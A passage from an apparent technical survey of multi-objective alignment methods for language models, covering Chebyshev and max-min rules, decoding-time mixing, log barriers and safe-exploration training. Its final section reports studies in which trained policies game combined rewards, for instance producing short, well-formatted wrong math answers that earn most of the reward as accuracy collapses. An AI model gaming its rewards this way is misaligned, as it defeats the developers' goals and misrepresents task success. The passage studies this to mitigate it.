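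| Distance from the best policy for each reward | 7; 4 | −4 | −3 | Helpfulness |

Standardizing usually means subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation. This makes the dataset's average response the zero point, which assumes that it is about equally acceptable on every dimension. That may be reasonable for STOMP's proteins, where the scores come from measurements of variants of the same protein. Chat data can be much less balanced. Suppose a harmless response scores 1 and a harmful one scores 0. If 95% of the dataset is harmless, a harmful response is 4.4 standard deviations below average. If only 5% is harmless, the same response is only 0.2 standard deviations below average, and the Chebyshev rule may give its harmfulness little weight.

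Dataset-wide standardizing cancels the constants C(x) on average, even if they vary from prompt to prompt, when the rule compares average rewards over the same prompts that supplied the dataset's averages. It does not cancel them when the rule scores each response separately. In both cases, the constants widen the distribution. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 within a prompt and independent constants have a standard deviation of 3 between prompts, the overall standard deviation is about 3.2, so dividing by it makes real differences between responses about a third as large.

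The statistics used to normalize the rewards have to come from a fixed source. GDPO normalizes each reward within a group of fresh responses, which works with a weighted sum because the sum only needs relative scores. But every reward then averages zero in every group, whether the policy is safe or dangerous, so a Chebyshev rule that compares those averages could not be used to identify which dimension needs improvement. STOMP trains on a fixed dataset, which provides stable statistics from the start.

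Each reward can be rescaled to between 0 and 1 using a running minimum and maximum, the lowest and highest scores so far. Nair, Singh and Tran used only the maximum, setting each target slightly above the highest grade so far. Rescaling assumes that the extremes are comparable across dimensions, and a single outlier can distort it. Suppose harmlessness scores have run from −2 to 2, so a score of 0 is halfway up the range. If a garbled response then scores −16, the score of 0 moves to 0.89 and its shortfall from the top falls from 0.5 to 0.11, which makes harmlessness look nearly solved. Using the 5th and 95th percentiles of a large sample instead would limit the effect of outliers.

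A developer can cancel the prompt constant C(x) by centring each reward on a reference response, which means scoring that response to the same prompt and subtracting its score. Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness. A refusal would be a poor reference for helpfulness, so they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the model as it was before reinforcement learning and used the estimated 85th percentile of their rewards, roughly the tenth-best score. They then applied a log-sigmoid function to the centred rewards, but a Chebyshev rule could use them without this step.

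The centred scores also have a natural unit. A score of −1 means the reward model predicts that people would prefer the response to the reference about 27% of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation would discard that meaning. But the unit is trustworthy only if the reward model's probabilities are well calibrated, and an overconfident model will produce shortfalls that are too large.

With centring, the developer's judgment therefore goes into choosing the reference responses. Wang and colleagues recommend a response that is good, that the model can achieve, and that the reward model can score meaningfully. Their reference for harmlessness is a refusal, which is nearly as harmless as a response can be, while their reference for helpfulness depends on how good the starting model already was. With a weaker starting model, the same answer would have a smaller helpfulness shortfall, so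 the Chebyshev rule would put more weight on harmlessness.

The last method in the table measures each shortfall from the best result that training on that reward alone can achieve. Qiu and colleagues' algorithm for an unknown environment does this by learning an extra policy for every reward alongside the main one. Adding a constant to a reward raises the target and the main policy's score equally, so the shortfall stays the same. No one has to pick a reference response, but the extra policies add a lot of computation for large models. HoE already starts from models fine-tuned on one reward each, so it could use their scores with almost no extra computation.

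The method assumes that falling one point short of the best possible helpfulness is as bad as falling one point short of the best possible harmlessness. It also assumes that the single-reward policies' scores are valid targets. If one of these policies has learned to exploit errors in its reward model, its score sets a target that no answer can reach without exploiting them too, and the Chebyshev rule keeps pushing the main policy to do so.

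## Worst-case aggregation without retraining the model

HoE and STOMP build the worst-case rule into training, so a developer who wants a different rule has to retrain. Robust Multi-Objective Decoding (RMOD) instead applies the max-min objective while a frozen model generates text. Projection Optimization combines existing models, each trained on one reward, and can switch between a weighted sum, the minimum and rules in between.

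### A game for every block of text

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, introduced RMOD. At each step a policy chooses the next block of text, z, and an adversary chooses the inner weights, as in the adversary form of the Chebyshev rule:

max_π min_w Σ_i w_i V_i(π) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

V_i(π) is the expected final score on reward i if π generates the next block and the original model generates the rest. The formula has no preference weights, so all rewards count equally.

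For fixed inner weights, the best policy has the usual exact solution: the probability of a block is proportional to π_ref(z) · exp( Σ w_i V_i(z) / β ). The objective is concave in the policy and linear in the weights, so the order of the maximum and the minimum does not matter. Substituting the solution leaves a problem that contains only the inner weights:

minimize over w: log E[ exp( Σ_i w_i V_i(z) / β ) ], with z drawn from π_ref

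This problem is convex and has only one unknown per reward, so solving it takes little time. At the optimum, all rewards with a positive inner weight have the same expected value, and any reward with zero weight has an equal or higher one.

Reward models score finished responses, so RMOD also needs a way to score partial ones. Son and colleagues sampled 4 or 16 responses per training prompt from the original model and scored them. They then trained a network based on GPT-2 to predict those scores from partial versions of the responses. RMOD avoids retraining the language model, but training this network took about eight hours on one GPU for each pass through the data.

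Generation then repeats four steps:

1. Sample several candidate blocks from the frozen model, typically 16 blocks of 16 tokens.
2. Estimate every reward for each candidate.
3. Start from equal inner weights and update them a fixed number of times using these estimates.
4. Append the candidate with the highest weighted value.

Suppose one candidate has values of 2.2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and another has 1.0 and 0.8. Equal weights favour the first candidate, by 1.1 to 0.9. Both candidates have a lower value for harmlessness than for helpfulness, so the exact solution puts all the weight on harmlessness and selects the second, safer candidate.

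Step 4 departs from the theory, because the optimal policy picks blocks at random while RMOD always takes the top one. If the candidates have the values of policies A, B and C from the earlier example, the exact inner weights are equal, and RMOD takes A or B. It cannot take C, because C lies in a dent. Choosing the candidate whose lower value is highest would select C. RMOD can partly make up for this later, since the next block's weights will favour whichever reward the last choice neglected.

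The effect of β also differs from what the exact problem predicts. Son and colleagues found that a strong KL penalty makes RMOD behave like decoding with equal weights, while a weak penalty concentrates the weight on the worst reward. In the exact problem, however, the policy can hardly move under a very strong penalty, so the adversary does best by putting all the weight on the lowest reward. Step 3 probably explains the difference. Its updates start from equal weights and get smaller as the penalty grows, so they stop long before reaching the exact solution.

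### How much the adversary adds

Son and colleagues tested RMOD with Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on 1,024 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded each response separately for the two qualities. A response won if the lower of its two grades was higher than the lower of the two grades for the original model's response.

| Method | Worst-case reward | Win rate, GPT-4o | Seconds per 100 tokens |
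|---|---|---|---|
| RMOD | 1.27 | 59.1% | 3.28 |
| Same decoding, equal weights | 1.12 | 57.6% | 3.14 |
| Model fine-tuned on RMOD's responses | 1.00 | 57.9% | 0.32 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 0.78 | 54.6% | 0.32 |
| DPO, equal weights | 0.39 | 52.8% | 0.32 |

Only the top two rows isolate the adversary's effect, because they use the same search and value network. The adversary raised the worst-case reward by 0.15, but the win rates judged by GPT-4o differ by 1.5 points, about the standard error of a single win rate. RMOD's larger lead over GRPO and DPO therefore comes mostly from searching through 16 candidates per block. Even best-of-16 on helpfulness alone won 58.5% of comparisons, in less than a third of RMOD's time.

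Short blocks make the search much more efficient. RMOD reached a worst-case reward of 0.95 with 16-token blocks and four candidates, compared with 0.80 with 16 candidates of up to 256 tokens, which amounts to choosing between whole responses.

On UltraFeedback, a general instruction dataset, Son and colleagues standardized five rewards. Safety scored lowest, and decoding with equal weights sacrificed it to raise the other four. RMOD improved safety and slightly lowered the others. When they removed safety, RMOD beat equal weights on all four remaining rewards. A decoder that maximized the average could not lose on every reward, so the equal-weight decoder must have failed to maximize it, perhaps because it chooses one block at a time using imperfect forecasts.

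The same thing happens in one of the paper's examples, where a user asks the model to name the ugliest part of its body. The equal-weight response scored 1.88 on harmlessness and −0.35 on helpfulness, while RMOD's response scored 1.41 and 1.15. RMOD's response was about half a point lower on harmlessness but 1.5 points higher on helpfulness, so its total was higher too.

Experiments on a third dataset, ValuePrism, increased the number of rewards to ten, with values such as autonomy and compassion. RMOD outperformed equal weights throughout, but the worst-case reward was lower for both methods with ten values. Some of that decline is arithmetic, since adding a reward cannot raise the minimum for a given response.

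Solving for the weights makes decoding only about 4.5% slower than using equal weights, but both methods are roughly ten times slower than ordinary generation. Fine-tuning the original model on 16,000 of RMOD's responses restores normal speed and keeps much of the gain, but the developer must then train again to change the rule. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) offers an approach to safety that needs less computation. It treats safety as a constraint, estimates one penalty multiplier on a small calibration set, and uses it for every response. Unlike RMOD's weights, a fixed multiplier can't adjust when a particular response starts to go wrong.

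### Mixing models trained on one reward each

Projection Optimization needs a policy for any weighted sum on demand. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, showed how to get one from models trained on single rewards, a method they call multi-objective decoding (MOD). If all the models started from π_ref and trained with the same β, each has the form π_i ∝ π_ref · exp( r_i / β ). Raising each to the power of its preference weight and multiplying gives

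Π_i π_i(y|x)^λ_i ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( Σ_i λ_i r_i(x, y) / β )

The weights sum to one, so the powers of π_ref combine into a single π_ref, and the right-hand side is the exact solution for the weighted sum.

The identity holds for whole responses, but MOD applies it token by token, averaging the models' log-probabilities with the preference weights and taking the highest-scoring token. This is an approximation because a token that scores well now may lead to continuations that the models score very differently. With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, MOD achieved 12.8% more overall reward than averaging the models' parameters. It did worse than training directly on the weighted sum when balancing harmlessness and humor. MOD has to run every model at each token and keep them all in memory, though storing them as adapters takes less space.

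Reward scale affects any such mixture. Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026), in *Swiss-Knife*, prove that when a decoder adds unnormalized scores, each reward's influence is its weight times the spread of its scores. They standardize each score within the current batch of candidates, which removes the effect of spread in weighted sums. As with GDPO, a worst-case rule could not use the standardized scores to find the neglected dimension.

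### Reaching the minimum through weighted sums

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, replace the weighted sum with a weighted power mean:

M_p(r) = ( Σ_i λ_i r_i^p )^(1/p), with p ≤ 1

At p = 1, the power mean is the weighted sum. Lowering p makes low scores count for more. At p = 0 it is the geometric mean by convention, and as p goes to −∞ it becomes the minimum. The preference weights drop out in that limit, so the rule becomes the max-min objective, not the weighted Chebyshev rule. The rewards must also be positive, so someone must again choose their zero points. Xiong and Singh set them by assuming that a known base policy has the same average score on every reward.

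Suppose a permissive policy scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, a cautious one scores 0.1 and 0.7, and the developer can mix them at random. Along the line between them, each extra point of harmlessness costs two points of helpfulness. With equal preference weights, the best mixtures are:

| Rule | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (p = 1) | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
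| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Minimum (p = −∞) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Using the minimum lowers helpfulness by 0.4 and raises harmlessness by 0.2. A developer who finds that loss too large can choose a less extreme p.

MOD cannot produce the policy for p below 1 directly, because its identity works only for weighted sums. Xiong and Singh therefore turn the problem into one about distance. They pick a level c and define a target set that contains every reward vector whose power mean is at least c. This set is convex. They then bring the policy's average rewards, minus the KL penalty, as close to the set as possible. In outline, each round goes as follows:

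1. Estimate the current average rewards.
2. Project them onto the target set, meaning find the nearest point in it. For the minimum, the projection raises every reward below c to c and leaves the others alone.
3. Use the differences between the projection and the current rewards, rescaled to sum to one, as the weights of a weighted sum.
4. Find the best policy for that weighted sum, average its rewards in with those of earlier rounds, and repeat.

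With c = 0.5, suppose the first policy is the permissive one. Only its harmlessness falls short, by 0.2, so harmlessness gets all the weight and the next policy is the cautious one. Using each policy half the time gives an average of 0.5 on both objectives, which is the max-min optimum. The mixture is balanced even though neither weighted-sum step returned a balanced policy, because the attainable average rewards form a convex set when policies can randomize.

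Xiong and Singh's result linking Euclidean distance to the max-min objective requires the level c to be close to the best attainable minimum, which the developer usually has to find by trial. At c = 0.3, the permissive policy already meets the target, so improving harmlessness would not reduce the distance. At c = 0.7, which no mixture can reach, the algorithm settles on rewards of 0.58 and 0.46, because Euclidean distance adds up squared shortfalls while the max-min objective depends only on the lowest reward.

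They prove that the method has sublinear regret, meaning that the average error per round shrinks towards zero, assuming each reward is a linear function of known features. The idea of approaching a target set by repeated projection comes from the statistician David Blackwell, and *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cautions that the classical guarantee requires an exact best response in each round. Neural policies trained with learned value estimates do not provide one.

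In the practical version, MOD supplies the policy in step 4, so changing p, c or the preference weights requires no gradient updates. The developer still needs a trained model and a reward model for each objective, and has to generate and score new responses to estimate the averages.

### From the worst reward to the worst-off group

The same mathematics applies when the numbers to balance are the satisfaction of different groups of people. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, brought this objective to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They took it from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which ranks outcomes by the welfare of whoever is worst off:

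maximize min_u E[ r_u(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here r_u is the reward model for group u. A single reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons averages the groups' preferences in proportion to their size. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on how far the resulting policy falls short for a group, and the bound grows as the group gets smaller and its preferences become more distinctive.

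Datasets rarely record which group a user belongs to, so the method first finds the groups. It assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's choices, refits each model on its assigned users, and repeats both steps. Training then alternates between finding the group with the lowest average reward and making a PPO update on that group's reward. Because this uses a hard minimum, it can have the same noise problems as the unsmoothed Chebyshev rule.

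Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on Tulu 2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating users from two groups. As the ratio of the groups in the data went from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy on the minority's choices fell from 70% to 42%, which is worse than guessing. They then measured how often each trained policy beat the original model according to each group's preferences, in three pairs of groups:

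| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| One reward model, 1:1 data | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| One reward model, 10:1 data | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The second number in each cell is for the group that was the minority in the 10:1 data. MaxMin-RLHF helped that group a lot, and its majority win rate was at most about one point below that of the best single-reward policy at any ratio tested. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so small differences mean little, but the minority's loss under 10:1 data appears in all three pairs.

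The experiment changes two things at once, because MaxMin-RLHF uses a separate reward model for each group as well as the max-min rule. A plain average of the two groups' reward models would also stop a large group from dominating a small one, but Chakraborty and colleagues did not include it as a baseline. The majority may also have lost little because the two groups' preferences were compatible, since a short, cheerful answer can satisfy both people who want short answers and people who want cheerful ones. Groups that want opposite answers to the same question would be much harder to satisfy together.

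Xiong and Singh treat one reward per group as a special case of their own problem, and their result for the minimum connects projection to the MaxMin-RLHF objective. They also allow groups to share the same reward models but have different preference weights and values of p, so one group might care mainly about helpfulness and another might insist on a high minimum. Each group then has its own target set, and the developer can aim for consensus by projecting onto the region where all the sets overlap. If no policy reaches that region, the algorithm searches for the closest one. Alternatively, the developer can minimize a combined measure of the groups' distances from their sets, and choose how heavily to weigh a large shortfall for one group against small ones for the others.

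Reward models fitted to different groups' comparisons have unrelated zero points, so the group with the lowest score may not be the one the policy serves worst. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) aims instead to give every group named in advance welfare comparable to the best that any fixed random policy could give it. Its guarantees also apply when people within a group disagree and, unlike Projection Optimization, do not require the groups to share a set of reward models.

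## Log barriers that keep each reward above a minimum

A max-min rule always works on the lowest reward, however good that reward already is. Developers sometimes know what level is good enough, such as a minimum harmlessness score, and want the most useful model that stays above it. A log barrier adds such minimums to the objective:

maximize R(π) + τ Σ_i log( r_i − b_i )

Here R is the main objective (for example, helpfulness), r_i is the policy's average score on reward i, b_i is the minimum for that reward, and τ is the barrier strength. As the margin r_i − b_i shrinks to zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so no realistic gain in R can offset a reward reaching its minimum.

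A training step follows the gradient

∇R + Σ_i τ / (r_i − b_i) · ∇r_i

With τ = 0.01, a reward with a margin of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.02, and a reward with a margin of 0.05 gets a weight of 0.2. If noisy scores make the 0.05 margin look like 0.01, the weight rises to 1, five times too high. Overestimating the margin is more dangerous because it lowers the weight just when the policy is about to cross the minimum.

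The barrier also keeps the policy slightly further above the minimum than necessary. In the Projection Optimization example, mixing the permissive and cautious policies lowers helpfulness by two points for each extra point of harmlessness. If harmlessness must be at least 0.4, the best mixture just meets this minimum and scores 0.7 on helpfulness. With τ = 0.1, training instead settles at a harmlessness of 0.45, where the barrier's weight of 2 equals this trade-off rate, and helpfulness is only 0.6. *C-MORL* (2024), which uses log barriers to fill in Pareto fronts outside language models, proves that under standard conditions the reward lost this way is at most τ times the number of minimums, which is exactly the 0.1 lost in this example.

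### How the barrier differs from smooth Tchebycheff

Both rules favour the weakest dimension, but the barrier's weights depend on how close each reward is to its minimum. The inner weights of the smooth rule depend on the differences between weighted shortfalls. Suppose two rewards have equal preference weights, μ is 0.1, and the targets of the smooth rule lie equally far above the two minimums. The table shows how many times more weight the weaker reward gets:

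| Margins | Log barrier | Smooth Tchebycheff |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 and 1.50 | 1.4 | 9.5 |
| 0.05 and 0.50 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 0.005 and 0.455 | 91 | 9.5 |

When both rewards are well above their minimums, the barrier has little effect and training concentrates on the main objective. As a reward approaches its minimum, the barrier's weight on it grows without limit, whereas an inner weight in the smooth rule never exceeds 1. The smooth rule will therefore leave a score very low if raising it would lower the other scores too much. The barrier prevents this, but the starting policy must already meet every minimum, because the logarithm of a negative margin is undefined.

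The barrier is less sensitive to reward scale, because multiplying a reward and its minimum by ten only adds a constant to the logarithm and leaves the best policy unchanged. The developer still has to choose the minimum, which is as hard as choosing a zero point for the Chebyshev rule.

### The Nash product

Without a main objective, τ no longer matters and the rule maximizes Σ log(r_i − b_i). This sum is the logarithm of the product of the margins, so maximizing it also maximizes the product. Maximizing the product is John Nash's 1950 solution to the bargaining problem, in which several parties divide the gains from an agreement. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) writes the solution as a sum of logs and calls the minimums "disagreement points", meaning what each party gets if the talks fail. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*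 (2023) points out that the sum of logs is concave, which makes it easier to maximize than the product.

The choice of disagreement points can change the result a lot. With both at zero, the Nash product picks the same mixture of the permissive and cautious policies as the geometric mean did, which scores 0.75 on helpfulness and 0.38 on harmlessness. With disagreement points of 0.1 and 0.3, the lowest score either policy gets on each objective, the best mixture scores 0.5 on both. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) study the Nash product for groups whose rewards have to be learned from comparisons. They note that the constant they add to keep every reward positive can also change which policy wins.

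*GTAlign* (2025) trains a language model on a product of this kind, √(U·L), where U is the user's welfare score and L is the model's. The reward is zero if either score is zero.

### L3Ms: lowering the barrier strength during training

*L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2024) applies log barriers to language models. The main objective is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, the average negative log-probability per token of example responses, which the paper calls perplexity. The method minimizes this loss while keeping each average reward at or above its minimum, b_i. This combines supervised fine-tuning and alignment in one stage. It also removes the KL penalty, so the developer does not have to keep a second model in memory.

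A very small τ would enforce the minimums almost exactly, but starting with one makes the problem ill-conditioned, so no single step size suits it. In the helpfulness example, the objective's curvature where training settles is 4/τ, which is 40 for τ = 0.1 and 4,000 for τ = 0.001. With the smaller τ, steps near the minimum reward therefore have to be 100 times smaller to remain stable. Far from the minimum reward, the barrier is almost flat, and such small steps would waste time. *CSPO* (2026) notes the same trade-off in Interior-point Policy Optimization, a 2020 method that adds a log barrier to PPO.

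The classical method optimizes fully with a large τ, lowers τ, and continues from the previous result. Full optimization at every stage would take far too much compute for a language model, so Dhillon and colleagues take one training step at each value. They lower τ exponentially from 1 to 0.000001 over one pass through the data. Convergence has been proven only for some simpler problems.

The starting model may violate a minimum, so Dhillon and colleagues replace the logarithm with a straight line once the margin falls below τ². The weight on a reward is then

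τ / max( r_i − b_i, τ² )

divided by the number of minimums. It can never exceed 1/τ, and it is defined for negative margins too. Before that division, the weights are:

| τ | Margin −1 | Margin 0.05 | Margin 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 0.000002 |

At first, rewards up to 1 above their minimums get the same weight as rewards below them, so training improves them all. By the end, rewards below their minimums get enormous weights and the rest get almost none. The steps still don't become huge, because Dhillon and colleagues clip the gradient and use a coin flip to decide whether each step works on the task or the minimums.

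The margin in the denominator is estimated with a moving average over many batches. This reduces the noise that the division would otherwise amplify, but the estimate lags behind the policy.

### What the L3M experiments found

Dhillon and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-7B on 340,000 examples from UltraChat, a dataset of instructional conversations. In the first experiment, they required the average response length to fall within a given range. This takes two rewards, the length for the lower limit and its negative for the upper limit. An equally weighted sum of the two is always zero, so it provides no training signal.

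The average length was within the required range in all ten settings. Ordinary fine-tuning produced 121.6 tokens on average, while a range of 50 to 75 gave 64.4 and a range of 100 to 112.5 gave 104.8. Perplexity hardly changed, ranging from 0.804 to 0.811 compared with 0.805 for ordinary fine-tuning. Length is a good test of the method because its units are easy to interpret.

The second experiment set minimums for helpfulness and harmlessness, using two reward models trained on Anthropic's data. The alternative method treats the weight on each minimum as a Lagrange multiplier, raising it while the policy violates the minimum and lowering it afterwards. Both methods met the minimums, with these perplexities (lower is better):

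| Minimum helpfulness and harmlessness | Learned multipliers | Log barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 0.822 | 0.818 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.822 | 0.814 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.825 | 0.820 |

The barrier did slightly better in all three settings. Perplexity has a standard deviation of 0.3 across about 1,700 test conversations, so each average has a standard error of about 0.007. Dhillon and colleagues also found that the learned multipliers were extremely sensitive to their learning rate, which may be the stronger reason to prefer the barrier. According to *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), a relaxed log barrier also avoids oscillation between the policy and the multipliers.

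The experiment measured success with the same kind of reward scores used in training, without human judges. The minimums also apply only to averages, so the coin toss between policies A and B would pass a minimum of 0.4 on both rewards. Dhillon and colleagues describe an untested remedy, which is to limit the share of responses that fall below the minimum. A developer can do this by scoring each response 1 if it meets the minimum and 0 otherwise, then requiring an average score of, say, at least 0.99.

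### Staying above the minimum throughout training

An L3M may violate its minimums for much of training. That is harmless if only the final model matters, but people may have to read and judge responses from the intermediate models. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Zeroth-Order Log-Barrier Policy Gradient (ZO-LBPG), which aims to keep every policy used during training above every minimum. It does not relax the barrier, so it has to start from a policy known to be safe, such as a supervised fine-tuned model that exceeds every minimum by some margin.

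ZO-LBPG learns directly from human answers, without reward models. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy generates responses, and evaluators say whether each one is acceptable. If 60% say yes, the Bradley-Terry model puts that response's margin at log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Averaging over responses gives the policy's margin.
2. The method subtracts a confidence width from this average and puts the result, a lower confidence bound, in the barrier's denominator. With an estimate of 0.05 and a width of 0.02, it uses 0.03, which increases the weight by two thirds.
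3. It changes the parameters slightly in many random directions and asks evaluators to compare the new responses with the old ones. Their answers show which directions improve helpfulness and harmlessness. Both policies use the same random numbers, so their responses stay identical until the policies pick different tokens.
4. It chooses a step small enough that no margin can lose more than half its value.

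The yes-or-no answers in step 1 provide the zero point that comparisons lack. A response is at the minimum when half the evaluators accept it. That is a fairly low bar for safety, but a developer could instead require a margin of 2.2, which corresponds to 90% acceptance.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every margin stays above cτ for some positive constant c, and that the trial policies in step 3 keep every margin at or above cτ/2. They also prove that the method approaches the best policy that meets the minimums. The guaranteed margin can be extremely small, because c shrinks exponentially with the number of minimums. With τ = 0.05 and the most favourable values of the other constants, cτ is about 0.004 for one minimum and 0.0000005 for three.

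The proof also shows why the margins need more accurate estimates than the gradients. An error in a margin changes the barrier's weight by roughly the error times τ/margin². At the smallest guaranteed margin, τ/margin² is of order 1/τ, so the margins have to be accurate to order τ², compared with order τ for the gradients. With d trainable parameters, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁸ + d⁵/ε⁷ human answers, ignoring logarithms.

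### Safe training in practice

Chen and colleagues first compared ZO-LBPG with a method that learns multipliers, using a small artificial problem with six states, three actions and three minimums. ZO-LBPG never violated a minimum in 2,000 rounds with any of ten random seeds, while 66.6% of the other method's policies did, or 68.9% with noisier feedback. But ZO-LBPG closed only about 60% of the gap in reward between the starting policy and the best safe one, or about 35% with noisier feedback. The other method closed 94% and 88%, partly by using unsafe policies.

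The second test used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open 3-billion-parameter model, with prompts from a safety dataset. Helpfulness started at 2.39, and the safety margin at 0.89:

| | ZO-LBPG | Learned multipliers | Helpfulness only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies with a negative estimated margin | 0% | 43.5% | 91.7% |
| Worst margin | +0.025 | −0.51 | −1.03 |
| Final helpfulness | 2.74 | 2.94 | 3.52 |

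The multiplier method averaged 2.86 even when only its safe policies are counted, so ZO-LBPG's caution reduced its performance. ZO-LBPG settled about 0.17 from the boundary, which is roughly one confidence width. More feedback would narrow that width and let the policy move closer.

Chen and colleagues trained only eight parameters of the language model. With the 8 million parameters of HoE's routers, the d⁵ term would make the theoretical bound too large to be useful. They also simulated the evaluators, using 256 per question, or about 157 million judgments for each 300-round run. The proof does not strictly cover these runs because they used measured error estimates instead of the theorem's constants. The experiment shows that the barrier can control a real language model's behaviour, but not that the method is affordable with human evaluators.

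L3Ms provides better evidence for barriers on larger models, because Dhillon and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with learned reward models. That model is still small by current standards, and they did not check safety during training.

### Barriers compared with Chebyshev

Nobody appears to have compared a log barrier directly with Chebyshev scalarization on a language model. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) compares the underlying principles in ordinary prediction, treating groups of people as bargaining parties. Each group's target is its best possible result, and its disagreement point is the result of a simple baseline prediction.

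In one example, Han and colleagues predict the incomes of workers in North Dakota from their age. The possible improvement over the baseline was about ten times as large for non-white workers as for white workers. The equal-weight Chebyshev rule achieved 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers and −74% for white workers, leaving white workers worse off than the baseline. A Nash product or log barrier with the baseline as its minimum would rule out that result. Han and colleagues instead maximize the smallest share of the possible improvement that any group receives, which gave both groups 57%. This is also a Chebyshev rule, with preference weights inversely proportional to each group's possible improvement, so the equal-weight rule failed because of the choice of units.

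Lu and Jiang (2026) ran the closest test on language models in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*. They trained models to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly, and compared nine existing rules with their own, COVER, which raises the weight on an objective when training seems to neglect it. The nine include smooth Tchebycheff, learned multipliers and Nash-MTL, which applies Nash bargaining to the objectives' gradients, but none is a log barrier.

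On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, smooth Tchebycheff and learned multipliers had the highest final accuracy, 0.44 compared with 0.42 for COVER, but their responses were three to four times as long as COVER's. The weighted sum averaged 0.36 over three runs. Nash-MTL did not beat COVER, and its accuracy fell by at least 0.10 from its peak. Most of these figures come from single runs, so the difference between 0.44 and 0.42 is weak evidence of a real advantage. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, smooth Tchebycheff, learned multipliers and Nash-MTL all improved accuracy, brevity and clarity together, while the weighted sum's accuracy fell by 0.20 from its peak.

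## Reward hacking when training favours the lowest score

Reward hacking may have caused the weighted sum's late loss of accuracy in Lu and Jiang's comparison, since a policy can raise a weighted sum by inflating whichever reward is easiest to inflate. Inflating that reward helps little when training favours the lowest score, but such training concentrates on one reward model, which may be wrong or may measure a goal the policy cannot reach.

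### How an easy reward takes over a sum

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) recorded such a takeover in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model on mathematics with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while accuracy fell from 0.26 to 0.09. The policy had switched to short, well-formatted wrong answers, which score 2 out of 3. Once most responses look like this, few groups contain a correct answer for GRPO to reinforce.

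The policy exploits the way the three rewards are combined. This differs from ordinary reward hacking, which exploits an error in an individual reward, because none of the three is faulty.

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove that training favours the easier of two rewards under any rule for combining them that treats them alike and gives some credit for earning just one. In their model, one action always earns the easy reward, such as brevity, and another sometimes earns the hard one, such as correctness. The two actions are equally likely to earn both rewards at once. If the hard action can fail, it earns less on average, and GRPO converges on the easy action from any starting policy. The proof uses the average update and ignores sampling noise.

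Giving the easy reward a smaller weight may only delay this. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on correctness plus a deliberately flawed reward for negative final answers. Nearly all answers ended up negative at every weight they tried on the flawed reward, from 0.1 to 0.5. If no response in a group is correct, the rewards take only two values. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the size of the gap between them, so a weight of 0.1 has the same effect as a weight of 0.5.

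Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection, keeps the weighted sum but adjusts the weights during training. A reward gains weight if its running average is below the others', if it fluctuates, or if it has stopped improving. Giving more weight to a reward with a low average resembles how the inner weights of smooth Tchebycheff work. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with fixed weights and 60.7% after training with adaptive weights. An earlier method that relies on reward levels alone reached 43.5%, so attention to the lowest reward may explain only part of the recovery. Format compliance was 70% with adaptive weights and 94% with fixed ones.

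### RVPO's soft minimum

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, combine rewards with a soft minimum. For m rewards it is

−(1/k) log( (1/m) Σ_i exp( −k r_i ) )

If all rewards have the same preference weight λ and the same target, this ranks responses exactly as the smooth Tchebycheff rule does with μ = λ/k. The result is therefore close to the average reward when the risk coefficient k is small, and close to the minimum reward when k is large.

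Suppose one response has rewards of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and another has three rewards of 0.7. Both average 0.7. At k = 5, the soft minimum is 0.50 for the first response and 0.70 for the second.

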